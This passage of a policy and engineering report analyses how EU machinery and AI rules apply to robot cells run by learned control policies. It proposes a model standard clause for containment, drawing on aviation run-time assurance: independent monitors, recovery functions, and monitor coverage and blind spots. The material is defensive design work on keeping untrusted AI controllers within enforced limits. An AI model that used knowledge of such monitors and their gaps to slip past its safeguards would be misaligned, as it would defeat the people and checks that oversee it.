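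Part B lists further categories, including devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Gowling WLG explains that manufacturers of these products need an outside assessor only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards. In the bracket cell, the scanner and the safety controller fall under Part B, and their suppliers normally handle the assessment. The cell as a whole is not listed in either part.

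The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) reports considerable debate about the term and considers it much broader than many technologists assume. The hardest case to classify is a model with frozen weights, which learned during training but no longer changes in use.

Gowling WLG takes the broad view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs certification by a notified body. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, offer some support. They cite dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment. A frozen detector is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

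The narrow view relies on another recital, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on outside assessment. The wording of Annex I also supports this view, because the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough by itself if every trained model were self-evolving. Even Gowling WLG's article describes safety limits that have to hold while the system "adapts and learns". However, the exemption also requires that the software be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which describes a conventional program better than a trained network.

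The narrow view fits the wording better, but it would exempt frozen detectors that raise the same concerns. A builder who wants to use a frozen model for a safety function should therefore consult a notified body before designing the cell around it. Under the narrow view, a policy that engineers retrain every month is probably not self-evolving either, because people make each change. A model that stores experiences from its work and uses them later is harder to exempt, because its behaviour changes even if its weights do not.

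The policy in the bracket cell performs no safety function, so it doesn't need a notified body on either view. But the dispute affects the rule on task and movement space, which covers self-evolving machines whether or not the learned part has a safety function. That rule is the closest to a containment mandate, and on the narrow view it doesn't apply to a frozen policy, which leaves only the general requirements.

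The Commission can amend Annex I by delegated act. It may add a category to Part A if the machines present a serious inherent risk and, for example, existing methods cannot assess that risk with certainty. The Commission could add machines with generative policies, but it would first have to consult experts and weigh the likelihood and severity of harm.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for *high-risk* AI on matters such as training data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists the product laws this rule covers. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, only a few provisions of the Act apply, including the classification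 rule, and the requirements have to come from the product law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. It requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the deadline.

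Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under each law. It adds that how well the new system works will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

The amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* reports that sections of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance to make Europe more competitive. The article presents the position of the European Trade Union Confederation, so its account of the industry's case comes from an opponent. The regulation's recitals similarly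 cite possible overlap between the two laws and the machinery sector's need for simpler rules.

The unions reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. They fear that the delegated acts will weaken the Act's safeguards. They also point out that standards cannot fill a gap in the law, because a standard can explain a duty but not create one. Their example is a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

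The unions' complaint of a "two-year limbo" needs some qualification, because the Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in all such products to 2 August 2028. The requirements would therefore not have applied to machinery before then, even in Section A. Their concern about the content is stronger, since an obligation to "reflect" requirements leaves the Commission some discretion. In the forklift example, the Machinery Regulation may already help from January 2027, because it requires self-evolving machines to record data on safety decisions. But if the braking model is frozen, its maker could argue that this duty does not apply.

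### Is a contained policy a safety component?

The delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI, so the builder of the bracket cell must determine whether the policy is a safety component. Under the AI Act's definition, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a component qualifies if it meets either of two tests, which can be called the purpose test and the failure test.

A component meets the *purpose test* if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider of the AI system determines that purpose. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for functions such as automation or performance optimisation. A policy that only moves brackets therefore doesn't meet this test.

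The answer could change if the supplier presents a feature, such as the hazard review in Gemini Robotics 2.5, as protection for people nearby. That feature probably has a safety purpose, even if the builder relies on other safeguards and gives it no credit in the risk assessment. A learned monitor that stops the arm when it sees a knife has a safety purpose for the same reason.

A component meets the *failure test* if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. If the policy commands full speed towards the worker's head and the safety controller stops the arm in time, the policy's failure has not endangered anyone. Without the special feeder, however, the policy could put the knife in the tray, where it might cut someone. The policy would then meet the failure test, even though ordinary hardware performed every safety function in the cell. The builder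 therefore has to check the whole hazard list to confirm that something other than the policy controls each hazard.

It is more natural to assess the policy as part of the finished cell, including its safeguards. A strict authority might instead ask what the policy could do without them, because safety controllers can fail too. Containment would then make no difference to the policy's status. But by the same test, almost every motor in a factory would be a safety component, since it could injure someone if nothing else stopped it. That would conflict with the aim stated in the recitals, which is to prevent the high-risk category from growing beyond what the risk justifies.

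The containment layer protects people but might let the arm crush a tray. Read by itself, the failure test could cover this property damage, but the Digital Omnibus added a rule that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation is not a safety component. The rule's exception mentions only dangers to health and safety, so a crushed tray probably would not make the policy a safety component.

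Even a policy that meets the failure test is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party conformity assessment. The bracket cell does not require it, because the cell appears in neither part of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I and the policy performs no safety function that would bring it under Part A. This is the strongest reason not to treat the policy as high-risk AI, because it holds however an authority interprets "endangers".

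The Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower definition of a safety component. The component must be intended for a safety function and sold separately, and it must be either unnecessary for the machine to work or replaceable by normal components. The policy has no safety function, so it falls outside this definition as well.

The table applies the AI Act's rules to four variants of the cell:

| AI in the cell | Safety component under the AI Act? | High-risk? |
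|---|---|---|
| Policy, with other safeguards for every hazard | Probably not | No |
| Policy, with no safeguard against the knife | Yes, under the failure test | Probably not, because the cell needs no third-party assessment |
| Learned monitor that stops the arm when it sees a knife | Yes, under the purpose test | Possibly, if it counts as self-evolving |
| AI camera that replaces the safety scanner | Yes, under both tests | Yes if it is self-evolving, and possibly even if it is frozen |

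An AI camera with a frozen model may be high-risk because devices that detect people fall under Part B of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. Its maker could avoid assessment by a notified body by applying harmonised standards in full. Under the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, a product can still be high-risk when its maker has this option, so using it would not necessarily change the camera's classification.

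### When an update counts as a substantial modification

Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*, a legal commentary, warns that a company may take on these duties by integrating or fine-tuning another company's model. Under the Machinery Regulation, though, a change counts as substantial only if it meets several conditions at once.

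Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" must happen after the machine was sold or put into service, and the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. Finally, it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

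| Change by the factory | New hazard or higher risk? | New protective device and changed safety control? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy weights that the builder planned for | No | No | No |
| New weights that nobody planned for, within the same limits | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| A gripper that weighs 3 kg instead of 1.5 kg | Yes | No, only a lower speed limit | Probably not |
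| Blades packed along with the brackets | Yes | Yes, for example a screen with a safety switch | Yes, if the builder did not foresee it |

With the heavier gripper, the factory may not legally need a new conformity assessment, but it still has to repeat some of the tests for engineering reasons.

Installing new weights is more likely to count as a substantial modification in a cell without containment. For example, the builder may have left out a height limit because the old policy always kept the gripper low. A new policy that lifts the gripper to head height increases the risk. The factory may then have to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controller, which could make the software update a substantial modification.

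A builder can reduce this uncertainty before the sale. The recitals of the Machinery Regulation call for the risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. For the bracket cell, the builder could state that the factory may install any policy whose commands fit the tested interface, as long as the brackets, gripper and work area stay the same. The manufacturer would then have planned for any update within those conditions.

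## Drafting the requirement

The law and ISO 10218 already include most of a containment requirement, but no published wording clearly obliges an assessor to treat a policy's movements as unpredictable. So an assessor can still accept a long run of placements without incident as proof that a cell needs no height limit. To close this gap, a committee must decide which document should include the new clause, which machines the clause should cover, and how much of the design it should specify.

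### Why the existing safety functions do not settle the matter

The clearest argument against any new clause comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adopts the principle of using existing safety requirements for AI except where they prove inadequate. By that principle, ISO 10218 could stay as it is, because its speed limits, position limits and protective stops work the same way whatever commands the arm.

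The functions are adequate, but an assessor who trusts the policy will ask for fewer of them. Nelson Shea describes a precedent in the 2025 edition, which added a requirement on a robot's lifting capability. She knows of no case in which the lack of this requirement had caused trouble, since a robot that could not lift its load would not work. She thinks writing it down still helps, because everyone who claims to meet the standard then claims the same thing.

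The case for writing down the assumption about policies is stronger than the case for writing down lifting capacity, because the problem can take longer to appear. A robot with too little lifting capacity fails on its first day, but a cell without a height limit can run for months before the gripper rises to someone's face.

### Choosing the instrument

The committee has five options, which differ in force and speed:

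| Instrument | Force | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, such as ISO/TR 20218-3 | None; it explains how to apply a standard | Project approved in October 2024, committee draft in March 2026 |
| Technical specification | Voluntary, but it can state requirements | ISO/TS 15066 came out nine years before the current ISO 10218 |
| Amendment to ISO 10218 | Voluntary, but customers and insurers may demand compliance | The last full revision took nearly eight years |
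| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity with EU law | The time to write the standard, plus the time to get it cited |
| EU delegated act | Binding | Has to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The figure of nearly eight years comes from The Robot Report, a trade publication. If a revision started in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in late 2034. By then, a factory that retrains its policy every month would have installed more than 90 versions. An amendment to one clause should be quicker than a full revision, but the committee could still finish it late. ISO's entry for Part 1 lists a due date of August 2022 and a completion date of February 2025.

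Part 1 would also be the wrong place for most of the clause, because it treats the robot as an incomplete machine and does not apply to robots made before its publication. A factory could therefore add a policy to an older arm without falling under Part 1. Part 2 covers the finished cell, where the policy, the gripper and the worker are all present.

The planned guidance document, ISO/TR 20218-3, is a guide to Part 2. The title of its ISO catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems* (2026), does not mention AI. The guide is already being drafted and could still explain how to assess a cell whose program nobody can read. But a technical report is not binding, so an assessor who wants to skip the height limit could ignore it.

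The delegated act, by contrast, would bind manufacturers directly, but under the European Union's Digital Omnibus it can cover only high-risk AI, and the policy in the bracket cell probably isn't high-risk. The act could therefore regulate a learned monitor that stops the arm when it detects a knife, but not the policy that controls the arm.

The act's content would not fit well either. It has to reflect AI Act requirements that, according to the Omnibus's recitals, address risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and poor accuracy. Those requirements are mainly meant to improve the AI system, whereas containment assumes that the system will sometimes fail.

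A more promising provision of the Omnibus obliges the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, without undue delay, for standards that help manufacturers comply simultaneously with the AI Act and product laws such as the Machinery Regulation. If the Commission words its request broadly enough, a containment clause could become part of a harmonised standard.

A voluntary specification on containment would carry some weight even before harmonised standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until then, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. After an accident, a manufacturer that had ignored a published specification would have to explain why.

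Aviation has a faster way of giving standards legal effect. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) accepted the 2024 edition of an industry specification for small aeroplanes in May 2025, with the agency's own changes. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), effective on 18 November 2026, does the same for the 2025 edition. The agency can adopt a new edition about every 18 months and replace any paragraph it considers too weak. Robot safety has no such arrangement, so a committee should keep its additions to ISO 10218 short and general enough to last.

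It is probably best to publish the clause first as a technical specification, as ISO did with contact limits, and to put worked examples into ISO/TR 20218-3. Cell builders would then try out the wording before the committee moves it into Part 2 and seeks citation in the Official Journal. This order carries the risk that the clause ends up as guidance, as the contact limits did when they entered Part 2 only as an informative annex, so the committee should write it with "shall" from the start.

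### Choosing the trigger

A clause needs a *trigger*, a condition that determines which machines it covers. Three candidates are "uses AI", "self-evolving" and "commands that cannot be verified before execution". A good trigger has to cover both a policy with frozen weights and one that engineers retrain every month. It also has to give a sensible result for a classical planner, which is conventional software that searches for a collision-free path around objects the camera detects.

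The wording *"uses AI"* covers both policies but also much else. A bracket cell with a taught path and a neural network that reads bin labels would fall under the clause, although the network makes the arm's motion no less predictable. Whether the clause covers the planner would depend on how the law defines AI. The Omnibus's list of AI types includes systems based on "search and optimisation", which would describe most path planners in use today.

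*"Self-evolving"* has the opposite fault. On the narrow reading, it excludes both the frozen policy and the retrained one, because people make every change to them. The FAA draws a similar line between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which adapts to its surroundings. That distinction matters for certifying the model itself. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile. But a containment clause does not rely on the model's safety profile, and a frozen policy can swing the gripper at someone's head as a learning one can.

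*"Commands that cannot be verified before execution"* comes closest to describing the problem, but it doesn't specify who verifies the commands or when. The braking filter PACS checks each piece of movement a few milliseconds before the arm carries it out. A manufacturer could argue that this makes the policy's commands verifiable, and so avoid the clause by using a filter that has no safety rating.

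Fixing the moment closes this loophole. The clause could apply whenever the company that builds the cell cannot show, before the robot enters service, which hazardous movements the control program may command:

| Trigger | Frozen policy | Retrained policy | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uses AI" | Covered | Covered | Covered under some definitions |
| "Self-evolving" | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
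| "Commands that cannot be verified before execution" | Covered, unless a check during operation counts | The same | The same |
| Movements that the builder cannot bound before service | Covered | Covered | Covered unless the builder can bound its paths |

In the last row, the treatment of the planner depends on where it can move the arm. If its code confines every path to a corridor above the table, the builder can cite that corridor as evidence, as with a taught program. If the planner can route the arm anywhere within reach, the assessor knows as little about the arm's movements as under a policy, so the same limits are appropriate.

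A manufacturer could also avoid a trigger that mentions random sampling by fixing the random numbers that the policy starts from, so that the same input always produces the same movement. A trigger about bounds would still apply, because two camera images are practically never identical and nobody can list all the images the policy may receive.

Existing guidance on machine learning does not address this problem. ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) covers how machine learning affects the risk assessment of machinery, but excludes AI in safety systems and applications designed to act beyond specified limits. A generative policy may exceed its limits without being designed to.

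### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation has had a standard for this situation since 2017. The current edition of ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers *run-time assurance*, which means monitoring a function that nobody has assured by the usual methods and taking control away from it before it causes harm. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea.

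F3269 applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through accepted aviation design practices, whether or not it uses AI. Its examples include nondeterministic and learned algorithms. In one appendix, the unassured function is a human pilot. A system on US Air Force F-16s takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. A containment clause for robots could similarly cover a person who steers the arm by remote control to record demonstrations.

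F3269 requires four components: an *input manager* that checks incoming data, a *safety monitor* that watches for unsafe conditions, a *recovery function* that provides a safe alternative, and a *switch* that connects either the complex function or the recovery function to the aircraft. The designer has to set an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the recovery starts. In the bracket cell, the front edge of the table is an outer bound. For an arm moving towards it at 1 m/s, the threshold is 35 cm before the edge, allowing 15 cm for the reaction and 20 cm for braking.

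The most useful requirement for robots concerns *coverage*. The designer has to determine the set of states $D_{\text{M}}$ in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and the set $D_{\text{RF}}$ from which a recovery function can keep the system safe. The protection exists only where both do:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{RF}} \cap D_{\text{M}}$$

The aircraft may use the system only within $D_{\text{RTA}}$. In the bracket cell, the arm may be able to stop in time from every permitted speed, but the scanner cannot detect a worker who bends down behind the bin. The builder would have to add a scanner to cover that spot or block access to it with a panel. The cell has a monitor and a stop, so it would satisfy a rule that required only those, even with this blind spot.

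Other points in F3269 are recommendations. The designer should keep the false-alarm rate acceptable, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes how the working group prepared the current edition and how its members have used the approach. One example is an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller, which has flown over two decades with a human safety pilot as the recovery function. Another is a German study of unmanned cargo flights, in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. A third is a design for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the earlier edition to a learned component, which may still behave unexpectedly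 as long as this cannot affect the system's safety.

These designs, studies and test flights do not establish that an authority will certify a learned controller on the basis of F3269. In the first edition of the standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), ASTM hoped that applicants would use it as a means of compliance. The FAA's lists for small aeroplanes concern a different standard, and there is no clear public sign that F3269 has gone through the same procedure. However, an FAA (2024) presentation includes run-time assurance among the agency's topics for safe AI.

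### Where the analogy with aircraft fails

A fixed robot arm can recover by stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do, but monitoring is harder for the robot. An aircraft's ground-collision system can look up fixed terrain on a map, while a worker's hand can appear from behind a bin and reach the gripper in a fraction of a second.

A ground-collision system rarely intervenes, while the bracket cell makes 20 protective stops an hour in normal work. A poor restart procedure there would do damage every day, so a clause for robots has to treat stopping and restarting as routine.

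The people near the machine also have different roles. In the learning autopilot that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot can act as a second recovery function by disengaging the autopilot and taking the controls. The worker who swaps the trays has only the emergency stop, and may be looking at the tray when the arm moves.

The largest difference between aviation and industrial robotics is in who reviews the safety assessment. F3269 requires components "to the necessary level of assurance", which the designer derives from a safety assessment. In aviation, an authority reviews that assessment before the aircraft enters service. The maker of a bracket cell usually declares its own conformity, and outsiders might not examine the risk assessment until someone is injured. A clause for robots therefore needs to state a minimum level of assurance.

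F3269 also does not cover hardware and software integration. Much of the danger in a robot cell lies there, for instance in a power supply or an angle sensor that both channels share. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) is more helpful here. Its preliminary recommendations for NASA include keeping the monitor as independent as possible of the system it watches and unaffected by the conditions that make that system fail. It also recommends that the protection itself create no hazards. In the bracket cell, a category 0 stop that makes the arm swerve into a hand would violate that recommendation.

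### Prescribing an architecture or a result

The committee could require particular components, as F3269 does, or only an outcome, such as that nobody suffers a contact above the injury limits.

Robot makers are likely to object that a standard prescribing components would freeze methods that are still immature. The history of F3269 supports this objection. The working group replaced the first edition after four years, and one stated aim was to make the requirements performance-based so that designers could choose among several architectures. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the group left some details out of the requirements because they were too prescriptive. A robot committee needs eight years for a revision, so it would take longer than the aviation group to loosen an overly prescriptive rule and should prescribe very little.

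A rigid rule could exclude some filters. F3269 is built around a switch between two sources of commands, but a braking filter slows the arm along the path the policy chose, so one source never clearly replaces the other. A robot standard modelled closely on F3269 might therefore leave the braking filter's status in doubt, even though this filter performed better than the barrier filter in Römer's tests near people.

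Prescribing only the outcome avoids this but doesn't tell builders how to prove they have achieved it. The FAA's existing rules for aircraft systems are performance-based, and the agency concedes in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing AI to market. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) write that the aviation literature gives designers relatively little help in judging how a system's architecture affects the effort needed to assure it.

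Test runs alone cannot establish PL d for a robot, so the evidence has to come from conventional safety hardware. That evidence is valid only if the policy cannot interfere with the hardware.

The best requirement is therefore that stated limits hold for any command the policy can send. Its only condition on the design is that whatever enforces those limits does not depend on the policy. The guidance document can describe how to achieve this, for example with a separate cabinet or an isolated part of a chip, and the committee can revise that document without reopening the standard.

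### A model clause

The author wrote the following clause as an illustration, and it does not come from any existing standard or draft. "Integrator" means the company that combines the robot, gripper and control program into a finished cell.

> **Control programs whose movements cannot be bounded in advance**
>
> 1. *Scope.* This clause applies if the integrator cannot show, before the robot enters service, which hazardous movements its control program may command. Checks during operation do not exempt a program.
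> 2. *Limits.* For every hazard, the integrator shall assume the worst sequence of commands that the robot's interface accepts and provide a physical safeguard or a monitored limit.
> 3. *Independence.* These measures shall work even if the control program fails, responds late or sends dangerous commands. The program shall have no means of changing them.
> 4. *Performance level.* Safety functions that enforce a limit shall reach the level that the risk assessment requires, and at least PL d (PL b for Class I robots).
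> 5. *Safe state.* For each hazard, the integrator shall define a safe state, the longest time to reach it and the hardware that maintains it.
> 6. *Evidence.* Analysis, fault injection and measurement shall show that the limits hold for any command the interface accepts. The program's past behaviour does not count as evidence.
> 7. *Updates.* A new program version needs no new evidence if the interface, task, tools, workpieces and limits stay the same.
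> 8. *Logs.* The cell shall record each intervention, its cause and the software versions, on a device separate from the control program.
> 9. *Duties.* The robot's manufacturer shall state the reliability, response time and stopping performance of its safety functions. The integrator shall be responsible for the complete cell and tell the user which harms the limits do not prevent.

The word "hazardous" limits the clause to uncertainty that could cause harm. If a policy only decides how far to open a soft gripper that could not hurt anyone, the integrator has nothing to contain. Paragraph 2 requires the integrator to assess the worst commands the interface allows, rather than estimate what the policy is likely to do. This gives integrators a reason to restrict what the interface allows. For example, a controller that rejects every target beyond the front edge of the table leaves fewer commands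 to assess, although only a safety function can count as the limit.

Paragraph 2 also allows a physical safeguard, because some hazards have no limit that a controller can measure. The feeder slot that only a bracket fits through would satisfy the paragraph in the case of the knife.

**Independence and performance level.** Paragraph 3 allows a shared computer only if the integrator proves that the policy cannot reach the safety part. The minimum in paragraph 4 follows the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, including the exception for small, slow and weak robots. Nagarajan and colleagues explain a similar principle in aviation, where the components that bound a function need the same assurance level as the function would, so the protection around a safety-critical function has to meet the highest level.

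The PL d requirement follows from the severity of injury, the exposure to the hazard and the chance of escaping it, as rated in the risk assessment. It applies even to a policy that rarely misbehaves, because a good record doesn't change any of these ratings with enough certainty to justify a lower level.

**Safe state.** Paragraph 5 requires the integrator to specify a time and the hardware that holds the safe state, so writing only "the robot stops" is not enough. For a robot holding a bracket in mid-air, the integrator could specify a category 2 stop within 0.55 seconds from 1 m/s, with the motors holding the arm and a spring holding the grip.

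The second sentence of paragraph 6, on evidence, is the most contestable in the clause. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an argument from work on autopilots that designers need not treat a complex function as a complete black box and can take partial credit for assurance they have already done. A robot maker could fairly ask for the same after a year of clean operation, but the credit would expire each time the policy was retrained. The committee could revisit the sentence if someone finds a way to carry evidence from one version to the next.

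**Updates.** Paragraph 7 lets a factory install new weights without repeating the tests. F3269 is likewise meant to allow upgrades of the complex function with few changes to the certification. Paragraph 7 also covers a policy that learns while it works. Each change in the model counts as a new version, and the limits remain valid as long as the listed conditions hold. This freedom depends on defining the task by its physical elements rather than by the wording of an instruction.

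**Logs.** Paragraph 8 names no storage period, because national and EU law may set different ones.

The clause places no duty on the company that supplies the policy beyond keeping to the interface, because none of the evidence depends on the quality of the model. This fits the FAA's view that responsibility for an AI system lies with people, such as its designer, and never with the AI.

Integrators have the most work to do, and many of them are small firms. According to the Omnibus's recitals, small and medium-sized firms face administrative burdens that call for proportionate rules. The Fraunhofer IKS warning about the cost of safety proofs applies most to small integrators. Buying the standards is the smallest part of their burden. ASTM sells F3269 for $104, whereas the bracket cell's four tests might take five days.

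The best reply is also in the Omnibus, which lets small firms file simplified documentation for high-risk AI and scale their quality management to their size, but requires them to keep the same level of protection. A robot standard could do the same. If the manufacturer supplies the data in paragraph 9 and the guidance document includes a worked design for a common cell, a small integrator can copy the design, calculate one separation distance and measure one stop. Under paragraph 7, it would not have to repeat this work for each new model. A firm that cannot afford the work can install a fence instead.

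The last sentence of paragraph 9 addresses a different worry, that a certificate for speed and distance may lead a factory manager to believe the robot is safe in every respect. Brat and Pai guard against this in aviation with the principle that run-time assurance does not remove the duty to assure the function it protects. F3269 likewise advises designers against using it to compensate for a poor function. A list of remaining harms is a modest remedy, since managers do not always read instructions, but the sentence would require the integrator to state, for example, that the limits do not stop the robot from packing a cracked bracket that fails later in a car.

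### The clause applied to three machines

| | Bracket cell | Fully fenced robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clause apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main protection | Scanner, safety controller, bracket feeder | Fence and locked gate | Fence and locked gate |
| Safe state | Arm at rest, grip closed | Arm at rest before the gate unlocks | Resting in a cradle before the gate unlocks |
| Can it comply today? | Yes, with existing hardware | Yes, with the least effort | Only with people kept out |

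**The bracket cell** meets the clause with its existing equipment, provided the feeder keeps knives out and a panel or second scanner covers the spot behind the bin. Its owner might still complain about lost output, and could cite the simulation by Thumm and colleagues in which a fixed stopping zone cut the robot's movement to 6.8% of normal.

But the people in that simulation stayed beside the robot, whereas the bracket cell's tray swaps take up about 4% of each hour (20 swaps of seven seconds each). A robot with a taught path would also have to stop for the worker, so the clause does not add to this lost time. The clause can add stops when the policy exceeds a limit, but it lets the integrator prevent most of them with a filter.

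**A fully fenced robot** is the strongest case for the critics' view that existing measures suffice. The fence keeps people away, and a lock holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped. The integrator needs no separation formula or contact limits during normal work, and paragraph 7 allows new policies without further tests.

The clause is still useful, because a fence designed for a taught path may be too close or too low. The policy may swing the arm to the edge of its reach, so the integrator has to place the fence beyond that edge or enforce a position limit. The policy may also release a bracket in mid-swing. An object released at speed $v$ can rise by up to $v^2/(2g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At 5 m/s that is 1.27 metres, so a bracket released one metre above the floor could clear a 2-metre fence less than about 1.2 metres from the release point. A speed limit of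 4 m/s would keep the bracket below 1.82 metres, provided a position limit keeps the gripper no higher than one metre. The integrator could instead put a mesh roof on the cell.

**A humanoid** meant to work beside people does not meet paragraphs 4 and 5. Its stop function depends on a balance controller with no known failure rate, as in the Siemens cell, so the integrator could not claim PL d for that function.

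Paragraph 2 accepts a physical safeguard, so the humanoid could still comply by working inside a fence whose gate unlocks only when the robot rests in a cradle that holds it without power. A switch in the cradle would confirm that the robot is in place, and the switch, the safety controller and the gate lock are all conventional parts with known failure rates. The balance controller would then have no safety function. But nobody could walk up to the robot while it worked, which removes much of the reason for building it in human shape.

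The clause would also need to appear in a second standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the European adoption of ISO 10218-1, covers robots for industrial environments and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the principles of ISO 10218 can also be used for robots outside its scope, but this is optional. For humanoids in factories, the natural place for the clause is ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots.

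Humanoid makers may call this clause a ban, and for now it does bar their robots from working beside people. It does so because the dangerous failure rate of their balance controllers is not yet known, not because they have legs or use neural networks. The clause allows a robot to work without a fence if its manufacturer can show that the balance controller averages less than one dangerous failure per million hours and that the whole stopping function still reaches PL d.
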